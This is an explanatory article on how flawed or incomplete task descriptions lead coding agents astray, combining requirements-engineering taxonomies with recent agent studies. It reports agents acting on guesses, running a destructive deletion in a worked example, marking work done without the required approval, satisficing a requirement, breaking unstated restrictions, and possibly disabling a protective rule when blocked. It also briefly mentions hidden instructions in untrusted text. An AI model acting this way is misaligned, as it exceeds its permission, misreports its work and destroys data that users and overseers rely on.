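# Requirement defects as a source of misbehavior in coding agents

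## How a request becomes an agent's action

A coding agent is a language model that reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. People describe the task in ordinary language, and they leave things out, use ambiguous words or ask for incompatible things. An agent that follows such a description faithfully can still write the wrong program or destroy data that somebody needed. Software engineers knew of this problem long before language models, and it gave rise to requirements engineering, the study of how people state what software must do and check those statements before building on them. A requirement defect is a flaw in the statement itself, as opposed to a mistake in carrying it out.

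Such flaws do more harm when an agent writes the code, because the person who describes the task now does less of the work that follows. Earlier tools completed a line of code, or the body of a function whose inputs and outputs a programmer had already fixed. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different role for the developer working with an agent, which is to define the task, supervise the process and review the result.

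### The loop

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, has access to tools and works toward a given goal. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call the harness, runs this loop. It assembles a text called the prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as a shell command. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the cycle ends when the model stops requesting tools and produces a message. That message often answers the original request, but it can also be a question to the user.

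Nothing in the loop itself checks whether the request was clear. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small agent for teaching and research whose loop takes 18 lines of Python. In Ark, the model must respond with exactly one of five actions: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish with a patch. None of these actions lets the model ask the user a question. The user can respond only at the end, when Ark displays the patch and waits for approval.

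According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the commercial agent Claude Code has a tool for asking questions and works in three overlapping phases: gathering context, acting and verifying. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, it stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. The model can therefore ask about a gap in the request only if it notices the gap.

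### The task specification

The task specification is everything that tells the agent what somebody wants: the request, any attached documents, the standing instruction files and the tests. Standing instruction files are text files in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness adds to the prompt in every session. The prompt also includes the vendor's instructions, a list of tools and a note on the current directory, but these mostly concern how to work rather than what the user wants.

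*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 projects that had received code from agents. It found at least one instruction file in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half. Averaged over four file formats, 81.2% of the files contain a section of dos and don'ts, 71.0% explain how to build or run the software, and only 29.9% cover security or secrets. The last three figures measure only which topics the files cover, so a file counted as covering security may still lack the rule that a given task needs.

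The model can also receive less than people wrote. Claude Code starts each new session without the earlier conversation. When a conversation becomes almost too long for the model to take in at once, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A restriction that the user typed an hour ago can drop out of the specification this way, with no sign on the screen.

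### One request and its gaps

Suppose that a product manager types one sentence into a coding agent: "Remove inactive users from the database before Friday's release."

The sentence has several gaps, though it is short and sounds clear. It doesn't define "inactive," which could mean ninety days without a login or an account that its owner has closed. "Remove" may mean deleting the records or only deactivating the accounts so that nobody can log in. The company has a production database that serves real customers and a staging copy on which it rehearses releases, and the manager doesn't say which one to use. The sentence also doesn't mention a backup. A retention rule recorded elsewhere, perhaps in a policy that the legal team maintains, may require the company to keep customer records for years, which would forbid deleting them. Requirements engineers classify these different kinds of gaps.

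### From the gap to the action

The agent starts by searching the project. It finds a table of users with a column for the last login, and a settings file with the address of a database. Neither shows what the manager meant, but together they make one interpretation very easy to code. The model supplies a definition, ninety days without a login, and continues. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, call this "assumption injection", in which the model fills a gap in the specification without asking what belongs there.

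Agents usually fill gaps in a request with sensible guesses, which is part of the problem. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed failures across 33 tasks and found that agents without information about the expected output produced work that was correct under some interpretation but did not fully meet the user's needs. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior when the target of an action was ambiguous. They gave agents operations tasks with phrases such as "the old one", which fit several objects. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from the files around them and acted on it instead of confirming which one the user intended.

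Next the guess turns into something that runs:

`DELETE FROM users WHERE last_login < now() - interval '90 days';`

The manager never mentioned ninety days. The command also applies to customers who use the service only through their own programs and never log in by hand. If the database's settings link orders to users, their orders may be deleted too. If the agent had written a cleanup script for the release instead of running the command, the same guess would have remained in the code until Friday.

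A harness can require a person to approve a command before it runs, but this gives less protection than it seems to. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each shell command. The prompt shows the command, but a manager who has never heard of the login column will not spot the missing definition in it. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Claude Code's terminal sessions currently start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Anthropic notes that the user can later rewind changes to files, because the harness saves a copy before each edit. The harness cannot rewind actions on remote systems such as databases.

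Finally the agent reports that it removed 1,204 inactive users and that all tests pass. Both statements may be true, but "inactive" here means whatever the model took it to mean, and nobody wrote a test for that definition. Onagh and Nayebi measured how convincing such a result can be. In their experiment, 72 people wrote small Python programs with a chat assistant, and all of them confirmed before submitting that the code passed their own tests. The 24 who did not have to write out requirements beforehand submitted code that failed an average of 21.5 of the experimenters' 33 tests, and they overestimated their score by about 23 percentage points. The assistant was ChatGPT-4o in a chat window, not an agent that runs commands, and the experimenters based some tests on rules that they found plausible but had left out of the task. The overconfidence is still notable because these participants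 had all taken a requirements engineering course within the past five years.

A human developer given the same sentence has more chances to notice a defect in it. She may recall that the sales team counts a customer as active until the contract ends, or that somebody deleted accounts last spring and spent a week restoring them. She also has a meeting and several days before the work is due, and will probably ask at some point, "You mean deactivate, right?" Onagh and Nayebi argue that generating code straight from a description removes the intermediate points at which people clarify, negotiate and repair a requirement before anyone implements it. Dong and colleagues add that real teams rely on unwritten conventions, which an agent has no ready way to learn. An agent can also act within seconds, and Valente's small agent took 23.5 seconds per task on average. Human developers misread requirements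 too, but they usually work more slowly and where colleagues can see the mistake.

### Three causes of a bad result

Suppose 300 paying customers cannot log in on Monday. The cause is a requirement defect if the manager meant closed accounts but nothing available to the agent conveyed that. It is an instruction-following failure if the manager wrote "deactivate, never delete" and the agent deleted the records anyway. It is a coding error if the definition was complete and the agent tried to apply it but wrote the comparison in the command backwards. No rewording of the request would have prevented that error.

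All three have happened in practice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 recorded sessions. In one, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with explicit navigation, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls. In others, developers told agents to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, but the agents marked them without it. An example of the coding error comes from one of Valente's tasks, which required Ark to rename a function and update every use of it. Ark changed the definition and the visible test but missed other uses of the old name, which broke the program.

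It can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from the specification or the agent. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) covers agents that read a requirement and settle for less than it asks. In one run, the agent's written reasoning described its choice as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The requirement was in the text, so the specification was not at fault. A useful test is whether a careful reader of the whole specification could have known what to do. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, applies a version of this test. If a reader cannot know that a behavior is required, the prompt is defective, and an agent does not fail merely by omitting the behavior. To judge what a reader could infer, the method looks at what many agents did on the same task. That evidence is imperfect, because agents may all misread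 the prompt in the same way, or recognize an unstated requirement and skip it.

One bad result can also have two causes. If the retention rule is in the project's AGENTS.md, the agent could satisfy both the rule and the request by deactivating the accounts. Deleting them then breaks a clear instruction, even though the request was also defective. Even people find such cases hard to classify. When two researchers in Tang and colleagues' study independently labeled the causes of 100 failures, their labels matched exactly in 65% of them. This disagreement makes any estimate of how much each cause contributes uncertain.

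### How experiments score an agent

Most experiments on coding agents use tests to decide whether an agent succeeded. The agent cannot see hidden tests while it works, so it cannot fit its code to them. Ark's incomplete rename passed all the visible tests but failed hidden tests. The pass rate is the share of tasks for which the agent's code passes all the tests, and Pass@1 is the pass rate with one attempt per task. Ark solved eight of ten tasks in one attempt each, so its Pass@1 was 80%.

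Under this strict measure, the agent that found its choice "likely acceptable" failed the whole task because it failed two of 69 tests. When tasks are hard, a pass rate can hide real differences. Onagh and Nayebi compared the number of failed tests instead, because only one of their 72 participants passed all 33. An average over repeated attempts also hides how consistent an agent is. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AM-Bench* that an agent that succeeds once in three tries on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and never on the rest.

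Hidden test results also need careful interpretation in studies of requirement defects. The tests reflect the full requirements, so if the experimenter deletes a requirement from the request, a failed test shows the effect of the deletion but little about the agent's programming skill.

Researchers who study an agent's questions need someone to answer them, but few can keep a person available for thousands of runs. They instead use a simulated user, a language model that has the full requirements and answers the agent's questions. The results then depend partly on how freely that model answers. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the questions unanswered and estimating their value from runs of the same task with complete requirements. This estimate assumes that the user would answer perfectly, but a manager who has never thought about what "inactive" means could not do so.

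### Two meanings of "worst"

How bad a defect is depends on how often it causes failure and how much damage the failure does. Huang and colleagues show how much the judgment of which defects are worst depends on what counts as failure. They ran 48 tasks with full information and then with parts of it missing. They scored whether the agent completed the task separately from whether it respected the task's restrictions, including those the request no longer mentioned.

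| Information given to the agent | Runs that completed the task | Runs that respected the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

If only completed tasks are counted, leaving out the restrictions appears to do no harm. Both low figures should be given somewhat less weight. In many runs without a goal, the agent reasonably stopped to ask for one but got no reply. The tasks also deliberately included tools that let the agent go outside the restrictions, so the 4.7% comes from a setting with more temptations than most.

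An agent may break a restriction without doing any harm, so the recorded sessions are better evidence of damage. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done, whatever the cause. In 90.50% of them, the only consequence was extra effort or lost trust. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove agents are safe, because developers were watching and caught much of the trouble themselves.

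Multiplying the two parts gives an average loss, which can be misleading. In an invented example, one defect spoils half of all tasks and takes ten minutes to repair each time, an average of five minutes per task. Another wipes a production database in one task in ten thousand and loses 1,000 working hours, an average of six minutes per task. The averages are nearly equal, but a small company might not survive the second defect. The wording alone doesn't determine which kind a defect is. Ji and colleagues stress that the same gap can be harmless on one task and catastrophic on another, depending on what the agent can touch. The manager's request wastes somebody's afternoon if the settings file holds the address of the staging copy, but the customers' records are lost if it holds the production address and there is no backup.

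## Classifications of requirement defects, applied to agent tasks

In the 1970s, requirements engineers began to list the ways a written requirement can go wrong, and most of the gaps in the manager's sentence about inactive users already have names in those lists. They made these lists for long documents that people would discuss for months before anyone wrote code. An agent's task specification is usually shorter, is spread across several places and can lead to action within seconds, so some of the old categories fit it better than others.

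### The standards

IEEE 830, a standard that the engineering association IEEE last revised in 1998, lists eight qualities of a good requirements document, and the lack of any of them is a defect. The document should be correct, unambiguous, complete, consistent, verifiable, modifiable and traceable, and it should rank its requirements by importance or stability. A requirement is verifiable if a practical procedure can show whether the software meets it, and traceable if a reader can follow it back to its origin and forward to the code.

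*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) applied three of the eight to requests for code. It defines a description as ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, contradictory if some of its statements conflict, and incomplete if it does not define a response to every possible kind of input in every possible kind of situation. Its example for all three is a request for the volume of a triangular prism. Without the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. When the request described a three-sided form stretched across a distance, the function computed only the area of a triangle. When the request mixed code with a textual formula, the function returned both.

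No short request can meet that definition of completeness if it is taken literally. The manager would have to cover customers who connect only through their own programs, closed accounts with unpaid bills, and many other cases. In practice, an omission counts as a defect only if someone needs the missing information to decide what correct behavior is.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, which replaced IEEE 830 in 2011, separates the qualities of a single requirement, such as unambiguity and singularity (stating only one thing), from those of a whole set, such as completeness and consistency (Femmer et al., *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells*, 2016). This distinction matters for agents because different people often write the parts of a task specification separately. For example, a manager types the request, a developer wrote AGENTS.md last year, and somebody else wrote the tests. Each text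 may pass review on its own and still conflict with the others.

### Meyer's seven sins

Bertrand Meyer published "the seven sins of the specifier" in English in 1985, and *Object-oriented requirements* (2019) quotes his definitions. He drew his examples from a problem that Peter Naur had stated in 1969, which was to rearrange a text into lines, breaking it only at blanks or existing line breaks and filling each line as far as possible without exceeding MAXPOS characters. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found seven errors in the program that Naur had proved correct. They partly blamed his problem statement and wrote a much more careful one, in which Meyer found six of the seven sins.

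Most of the examples below come from their text, as the commentary *On formalism in specifications* (2016) describes it. The example of silence comes from Naur's text, and the last two are invented.

| Sin | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words that add no information about the problem | "Non-empty sequence" on one line, "one or more characters" on the next |
| Silence | A feature of the problem that the text never covers | No rule for a word longer than MAXPOS |
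| Overspecification | A detail of a possible solution instead of the problem | Rules for an end-of-text character that only certain systems used |
| Contradiction | Incompatible descriptions of one feature | The input is a stream of characters in one place and a sequence of words in another |
| Ambiguity | Wording that allows at least two interpretations | Correct output up to "the point of the error", which could be a letter or a word |
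| Forward reference | Use of a notion before the text defines it | A rule about "short lines" ten paragraphs before their definition |
| Wishful thinking | A demand that nobody could realistically check | "Every reader shall find the output pleasant" |

Specialists disagree about how to classify some defects. Meyer treats "remorse", a condition that the writer adds long after the definition it changes, as a kind of noise. According to the commentary, such a condition carries information but comes too late. One reader of the commentary denied that the table's example of a contradiction is a contradiction, because the text merely allows the program to view the characters as words.

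Goodenough and Gerhart's version was four times as long as Naur's. Meyer (2018) concludes in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* that every explanation added to fill a possible gap creates more room for confusion and a need for more explanation. Instruction files for agents can grow the same way if developers add a line after each mistake. To avoid this, Meyer wrote the problem in mathematics first and then translated the result back into English. The resulting text was half as long as Goodenough and Gerhart's.

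His version still leaves a choice. If a line holds four characters and the text is "a b cc", the program may break it after "a" or after "b", because both use one line break and stay within the limit. Naur's rule about filling each line allows only the break after "b". Whether this choice is a defect depends on whether anyone cares where the break falls.

### Requirements that are clear but wrong

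Meyer's list has no entry for a clear requirement that asks for the wrong thing. Axel van Lamsweerde, a requirements researcher, included one in his 2009 textbook. He separates errors, which can seriously damage the software, from less harmful flaws. The errors are omission, contradiction, ambiguity, unmeasurability (nobody can test whether a solution meets the requirement) and inadequacy (the requirement does not state what the situation calls for). The flaws include noise, overspecification, poor structure and opacity (a reader cannot see why the requirement is there). "Delete every user who has not logged in for ninety days" is much clearer than the manager's sentence, but it is inadequate if the company must keep those records.

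Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave explained in the 1990s why a reader cannot find such an error in the text alone. They distinguished the machine, meaning the software that somebody wants built, from its environment, the part of the real world that the machine should improve. For requirements, Zave writes, the environment "is the only thing" that matters. A requirement describes how the environment should be. A specification, in their narrower use of the word, describes only what the machine does at the boundary, where it can read and set values. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the link between them as a formula:

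{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

The requirement (Req) holds if the machine meets the specifications (SPEC), the assumptions about the world (ASM) and the domain properties such as physical laws (DOM) are true, and none of these contradict each other.

His example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is to release the brake when the motor speeds up. The software can only read one variable and set another, so its specification is to set `handBrakeCtrl` to "off" when `motor.Regime` is "up". Two assumptions connect these variables to the world: `motor.Regime` is "up" exactly when the motor speeds up, and the brake releases exactly when `handBrakeCtrl` is "off". Replacing each variable's value with the matching fact turns the specification into the requirement.

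The designers also want the brake to release when the driver wants to start. For this, they also assume that the motor speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioner also speeds it up, so the brake would release when the driver did not want to move. The derivation is valid, but one of its assumptions is false. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a similar error may explain a serious incident with an Airbus A320 on a rainy day in Warsaw. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that the wheels turn exactly when the plane moves along the runway, which is false when the plane slides on water.

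The manager's request has the same structure. Suppose the requirement is that customers who have stopped using the service no longer have accounts. The agent can read only the column for the last login, so it writes a command that deletes rows with a last login more than ninety days ago. The command satisfies the requirement only if every customer with an old login date has left, but customers who connect through their own programs can have an old login date and still be using the service. Tests that check the command against the ninety-day rule will not reveal this error.

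### Kinds of ambiguity

In the early 2000s, Daniel Berry and Erik Kamsties classified ambiguity in requirements using distinctions from linguistics. Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings. The "users" of a database can be the company's customers or the login roles that programs use to connect to the database. Syntactic ambiguity comes from grammar that allows several structures. In "Remove inactive users and administrators", the adjective may or may not apply to the administrators. Semantic ambiguity can remain when the words and the grammar are clear. "An administrator must approve every deletion" may call for one administrator who approves them all, or allow a different one each time.

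Pragmatic ambiguity depends on the situation in which a sentence is used. In "Archive their orders, then delete them", "them" may refer to the orders or the users. The phrase "the old one", which led agents to the wrong object in Ji and colleagues' operations tasks, is also pragmatically ambiguous. Berry and Kamsties also discuss vagueness, where a word has a recognizable meaning but no sharp boundary. "Inactive" is vague even if everybody agrees that it concerns recent use, because nobody has said how recent.

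These distinctions help show what an agent needs to choose an interpretation. The agent may be able to learn what "users" means by checking the database. But if the company has never decided how many administrators must approve a deletion, no file in the project will contain the answer.

### Requirement smells

A requirement smell is a surface sign of a possible defect, such as a passive verb or a vague adjective. The term follows "code smell", which programmers already used for signs of trouble in code. Femmer and colleagues derived their smells from the language criteria in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, which warn against superlatives, subjective language and unverifiable terms. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (2023) identifies nine smells common in the financial industry, including verbs that do not define a precise action.

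A smell check could flag "remove" and "inactive" in the manager's sentence, but not the missing backup or the retention rule, because the sentence mentions neither. The smell called "incomplete requirement", one of the nine, refers to a sentence that states a condition without saying how the system should respond. A grammar check can find that kind of gap, but most of the gaps that endanger the customers' records leave the sentence grammatically complete.

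A smell's label can also obscure the actual defect in a requirement. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) sorts smells into lexical, syntactic and semantic ones and gives pairs of requirements for a dice game. In one pair, a rule that the player with the most points wins becomes "one player shall be the winner". The paper labels this an ambiguity, but the new sentence is incomplete because it leaves out how to choose the winner. Another pair starts from a rule to triple a count of 2 and halve other even counts. Deleting "but not 2" leaves instructions to both triple and halve a count of 2, a contradiction that the paper classifies as a syntactic smell.

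Their categories come from an ontology of quality factors that Frattini and colleagues published in 2022. The ontology is a structured vocabulary, and a quality factor is a property of the text, such as sentence length or passive voice, that researchers use as evidence of its quality. Frattini and colleagues built the first version from 105 studies and put it online for others to extend. It gives researchers common names for smells that many of them had described separately.

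### What researchers study and what projects report

Those 105 studies came from a mapping study, a survey of what a field has and has not examined. Montgomery and colleagues (2022) searched 6,905 articles for empirical studies of requirements quality. They identified 12 quality attributes, the most prominent being ambiguity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Of the attributes' 111 subtypes, ambiguity had the most. Most of the studies proposed techniques for improving requirements, and very few gathered evidence on what makes a requirement good.

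The amount of research on a type of defect is a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* sorted 588 defects from four and a half years of a Bosch automotive project by the eight qualities of IEEE 830. Incorrectness and incompleteness accounted for 61% of the defects, and incompleteness and inconsistency cost the most to fix. *Characterizing Requirements Smells* (Gentili and Falessi, 2024) reports different results from interviews with ten experienced practitioners at the safety-critical company MBDA Italy, who considered ambiguity and poor verifiability the most severe problems, and ambiguity and complexity the most frequent.

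Each result comes from a single company. The Bosch figures count reported defects, while the interviews record impressions. Ambiguity may also be easier to remember and study because it is visible in a sentence, while an omission often shows only when somebody needs the missing answer. The Bosch result therefore seems the better guide to damage, though a car project differs greatly from a request to an agent.

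Work on code generation often narrows the list to ambiguity, contradiction and incompleteness. *WiseSpec* (2026), a system that rewrites weak requirements before a model writes code, classifies every deficiency as a conflict, an omission or an ambiguity, and treats these types as mutually exclusive and exhaustive. But "inactive" fits two of them. It is an ambiguity because two definitions are plausible, and an omission because the text gives neither. The label matters little here, since the remedy in both cases is to ask for the definition. A more important problem is that a clear instruction to delete the wrong records fits none of the three types if the specification gives no sign of the mistake.

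### The 2025 taxonomy of prompt defects

*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a new list of 27 kinds of prompt defect, derived from research papers and vendors' guidelines. The defects fall into six categories: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability and engineering.

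The specification and intent category mostly repeats the older work. Its entries are ambiguous instructions, underspecified constraints, conflicting instructions and intent misalignment, the last of which is close to van Lamsweerde's inadequacy. Several entries in other categories also have older names. Irrelevant context is noise, and a prompt that asks the model to translate, optimize and summarize code at once lacks singularity. "This fix didn't solve the issue" is pragmatically ambiguous when the model has suggested several patches. A prompt that wrongly states that a function always returns a positive integer contains a false assumption of the kind that Zave and Jackson wanted engineers to write down and question.

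The additions mostly concern what happens between the writer and the model. Text from an untrusted source can contain hidden instructions, and a prompt that mixes the developer's rules with a user's words may let the user override the rules. In a long conversation, an early instruction such as "do not change database schema" can drop out of the model's input. The older lists had little reason to cover such losses, since a requirements document stays complete while a programmer reads it. Entries on caching and inefficient examples are also new, but they mainly affect cost and speed.

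Tian and colleagues define a defect as a failure that appears with a particular model, context limit and set of acceptance criteria. A prompt can therefore stop being defective when a better model is used. This makes sense for prompts that are too long, but not for the manager's sentence, because even a far better model could not work out which users the manager meant without access to that information. The definition also counts some instruction-following failures as defects, such as when a model uses one testing tool although the prompt still names another.

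None of the 27 kinds of defect directly covers what an agent may do to outside systems. The closest entry on limits, "unbounded output", is about the length of an answer, not the number or effect of the commands an agent runs.

### The types applied to the manager's request

The table applies the old defect types to invented variants of the request and adds three needs specific to agents. The last column gives a judgment about whether the project's files could resolve the problem.

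| Defect type | Variant of the request | What an agent might do | Can the project's files resolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | "Remove inactive users," with no definition of "inactive" | Choose ninety days without a login | Sometimes, if they record the intended definition |
| Ambiguity | "Remove" could mean delete or deactivate | Delete the records | Sometimes, if earlier cleanups followed one practice |
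| Contradiction | "Delete inactive users, but keep all customer records for seven years" | Follow one instruction and ignore the other | They may show a compromise, but not who has the final say |
| Inadequacy | "Delete users after ninety days," though the manager wants only closed accounts gone | Do exactly as told | Rarely |
| False assumption | "The last login shows who still uses the service" | Delete customers who connect through programs | Often, if the code for those connections is in the project |
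| Unverifiability | "Make sure no customer minds" | Report success without a meaningful test | No |
| Overspecification | "Go through the users one by one and delete each" | Write a slow loop where one command would do | Often, unless the manager had a reason for the method |
| Noise | The request includes last year's meeting notes | Apply an outdated rule from the notes | Sometimes |
| Forward reference or remorse | An exception for customers under contract appears forty lines later | Usually apply it, if the agent reads to the end first | Yes, if the exception is clear |
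| Lack of singularity | "Remove inactive users, update the library and tidy the settings page" | Finish two jobs and neglect the third | The request already names all three |
| Opacity | "Never touch the table `accounts_old`," with no reason | Treat the rule as outdated | Sometimes, if the project's history explains it |
| Permitted actions missing | The request doesn't say whether to run a deletion or only write a script | Run it | Only if a standing instruction covers it |
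| Target environment missing | "The database" could be production or staging | Use the address in the settings file | They show which one is reachable, not which one the manager meant |
| Stopping point missing | The request doesn't say what to do if the deletion fails | Remove whatever blocks it | Rarely |

Flaws of presentation matter less for an agent that can search the project. It can look up a term that the request uses before defining it, and find the name of a table that the manager forgot to mention. Good order still helps because, as Tian and colleagues warn, models may give too little weight to instructions that come late. Noise may matter more than it did, because people can now easily paste an entire log file or a year of notes into a request.

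Reading the code helps less with omissions about what somebody wants. Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, separates descriptive statements, about how things are, from prescriptive ones, about how they should be. Existing code is mainly evidence of how the program works now. Suppose the agent finds a nightly job that marks users as inactive after thirty days so that the company can send them a reminder. The agent has learned the program's definition of "inactive", but the manager may never have heard of the job. The discovery makes a wrong guess look better supported and could discourage the agent from asking.

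The last three needs in the table concern the agent's own conduct. IEEE 830 advised writers to describe the software product and leave the process of producing it to other documents. That division worked when contracts, passwords and office habits limited what a developer could do. A new employee would rarely have had access to the production database on the first day, but an agent may have it within seconds of reading the request. The requirements therefore have to cover two machines in Jackson's sense, the program that the agent writes and the agent itself.

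A missing permission would count as an omission in a traditional classification, but a reviewer who checks only whether the requirements describe the software's behavior would not look for it. The finished task may not reveal the gap either, as Huang and colleagues' runs without restrictions showed.

Failing to specify the target environment is an old problem, but the stakes are higher with agents. Jackson asked engineers to give each basic term a designation, a precise statement of what it refers to in the world, and van Lamsweerde remarks that people often neglect this step. In a requirements document, "the database" could stay a general notion until somebody installed the software, but an agent that runs commands has to connect to a particular one.

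A stopping point has to cover what happens when something goes wrong as well as when the task is done. Acceptance criteria in older documents describe the finished product but seldom tell a worker when to give up. If the database blocks the deletion of users who still have orders, a developer would probably call the manager, while an agent might delete the orders too or disable the rule that protects them. The manager could prevent this by adding one sentence: "If anything blocks the deletion, or it would affect more than fifty accounts, stop and show me the list."

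## Missing information

Code must do something specific even where the request leaves the behavior unspecified. A command that removes inactive users needs a cutoff in days, and a function that finds no result must return something or raise an error. If the task specification doesn't cover the case and the agent doesn't ask, the model makes its own default choice. Most defaults are harmless, which makes the harmful ones hard to spot.

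### How a model fills a gap

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines such a choice by three conditions: the prompt doesn't contain it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but change the program's behavior. The agent's ninety-day definition of "inactive" meets all three. Sixty days would also have satisfied the manager's request, but the agent would have deleted more accounts.

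In one of Wu's examples, a developer asks for a system that checks passwords and returns a session token, which keeps a user logged in. Typical generated code contains at least five decisions the developer didn't ask for, in fewer than a dozen lines. It hashes passwords with MD5, which is now too weak for the purpose. It issues tokens that never expire and raises a bare exception after three failed attempts. It also keeps sessions in memory, where a restart erases them, and searches its records one by one.

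Requests for small tasks leave out information too. When GPT-4o was asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, it wrote seven lines of code that return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves. The code stops at the first pair it finds and returns an empty list if there is none. A program that calls this code and expects an error when there is no pair would carry on with the empty list.

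Across 180 deliberately ambiguous tasks, Wu counted an average of 3.8 such assumptions per task and at least two in every task. Assumptions about checking inputs appeared in 86% of the tasks and assumptions about signaling failure in 81%. Assumptions about storing data appeared in only 4%, though a wrong one can do far more damage. Most of these tasks are short, so a request that affects a whole project probably requires more assumptions.

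Some prompts include explicit instructions to fill gaps in the requirements. For example, the coding-stage prompt in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying requirements, includes an instruction to implement any unspecified detail in a reasonable way.

### Why the default is often right

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured defaults in four recent agents, two built on Claude models and two on GPT models. They gave each agent a small web project with no examples to copy and asked it to add an endpoint, an address at which the program answers requests. The task left six choices open, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text, and the hidden tests accepted either version. In 359 of 360 runs, the agents made the same choices. Each default was the most direct way to write the code. The agents returned values as the program stores them, added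 no wrapper, and used the shorter name. A programmer who left such a detail open would often expect the same choice.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. The study used 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of them, and automatic checks measured how often the answers met each of the 20. An unstated requirement counted as guessed if at least 98% of the answers met it. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements on average.

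| Type of requirement | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| Already present in developers' published prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Found by analyzing models' mistakes | 21.5% |

The models did well on requirements that many users share, such as starting with a summary, which their developers had probably trained into them. They did badly on special cases, such as warning travelers about weather that affects an activity. The 22.9% may be too high, because the checks counted a conditional requirement as met whenever its condition didn't apply. The overall rate also depends on the task, and was only 25.1% for health advice and lesson plans.

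Developers seem to write down much that the model would do anyway and leave out the exceptions it needs. The manager's sentence fits this pattern. An agent hardly needs to be told to write a valid command, but no default behavior would lead it to protect customers who connect only through their own programs.

A coding task that *TestJack* examined had the same kind of gap. The program let users enter an output format and a file name, separated by a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The prompt didn't specify what to do if the file name also contained a colon. The reference solution handled this case, but many agents' solutions did not. Adding one sentence that told the agent to split only at the first colon would have closed the gap.

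Sometimes the missing rule is in the project, but somewhere the agent overlooks. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent translating an old system kept the checks written directly in the code but dropped rules that depended on optional parameters or on settings loaded at startup, including one that blocked the deletion of certain codes. The agent was partly at fault, since a careful reader could have found that rule, but the remedy is still to state it explicitly.

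### Why the default is unstable

A default that works today can fail after a change that seems unrelated. Yang and colleagues measured how much a model's success on the same requirement varied from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was 8.9 percentage points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from conflicts with other requirements in the prompt. After the researchers excluded those conflicts, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but remained above seven for unstated ones.

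Changing the model has a similar effect. When the researchers moved prompts between versions of GPT-4o or of Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share of stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A team that relied on easily skimmed answers could have lost them without changing its prompt.

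These models are old, and most of the tasks involved writing text. The newer agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment made very consistent default choices, but existing code could override them. When all six existing endpoints made the opposite choice, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. Files that handled the same kind of data as the new endpoint had the most influence. Agents adopted the opposite choice in 96% of runs when only those three files used it, compared with 4% when only the other three did.

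The number of examples didn't fully explain the choice either. In one setting, GPT-6 Sol saw the unusual version in two of the three closest files. Moving those two examples to different files changed its choice from 0 of 15 runs to 15 of 15.

An agent's default can therefore be predictable in an empty project but change when somebody adds a file. The choices in this experiment were harmless by design, since either version passed the tests. If agents make riskier choices in the same way, an agent may delete or deactivate the accounts of the manager's customers depending on what the nearest old script does.

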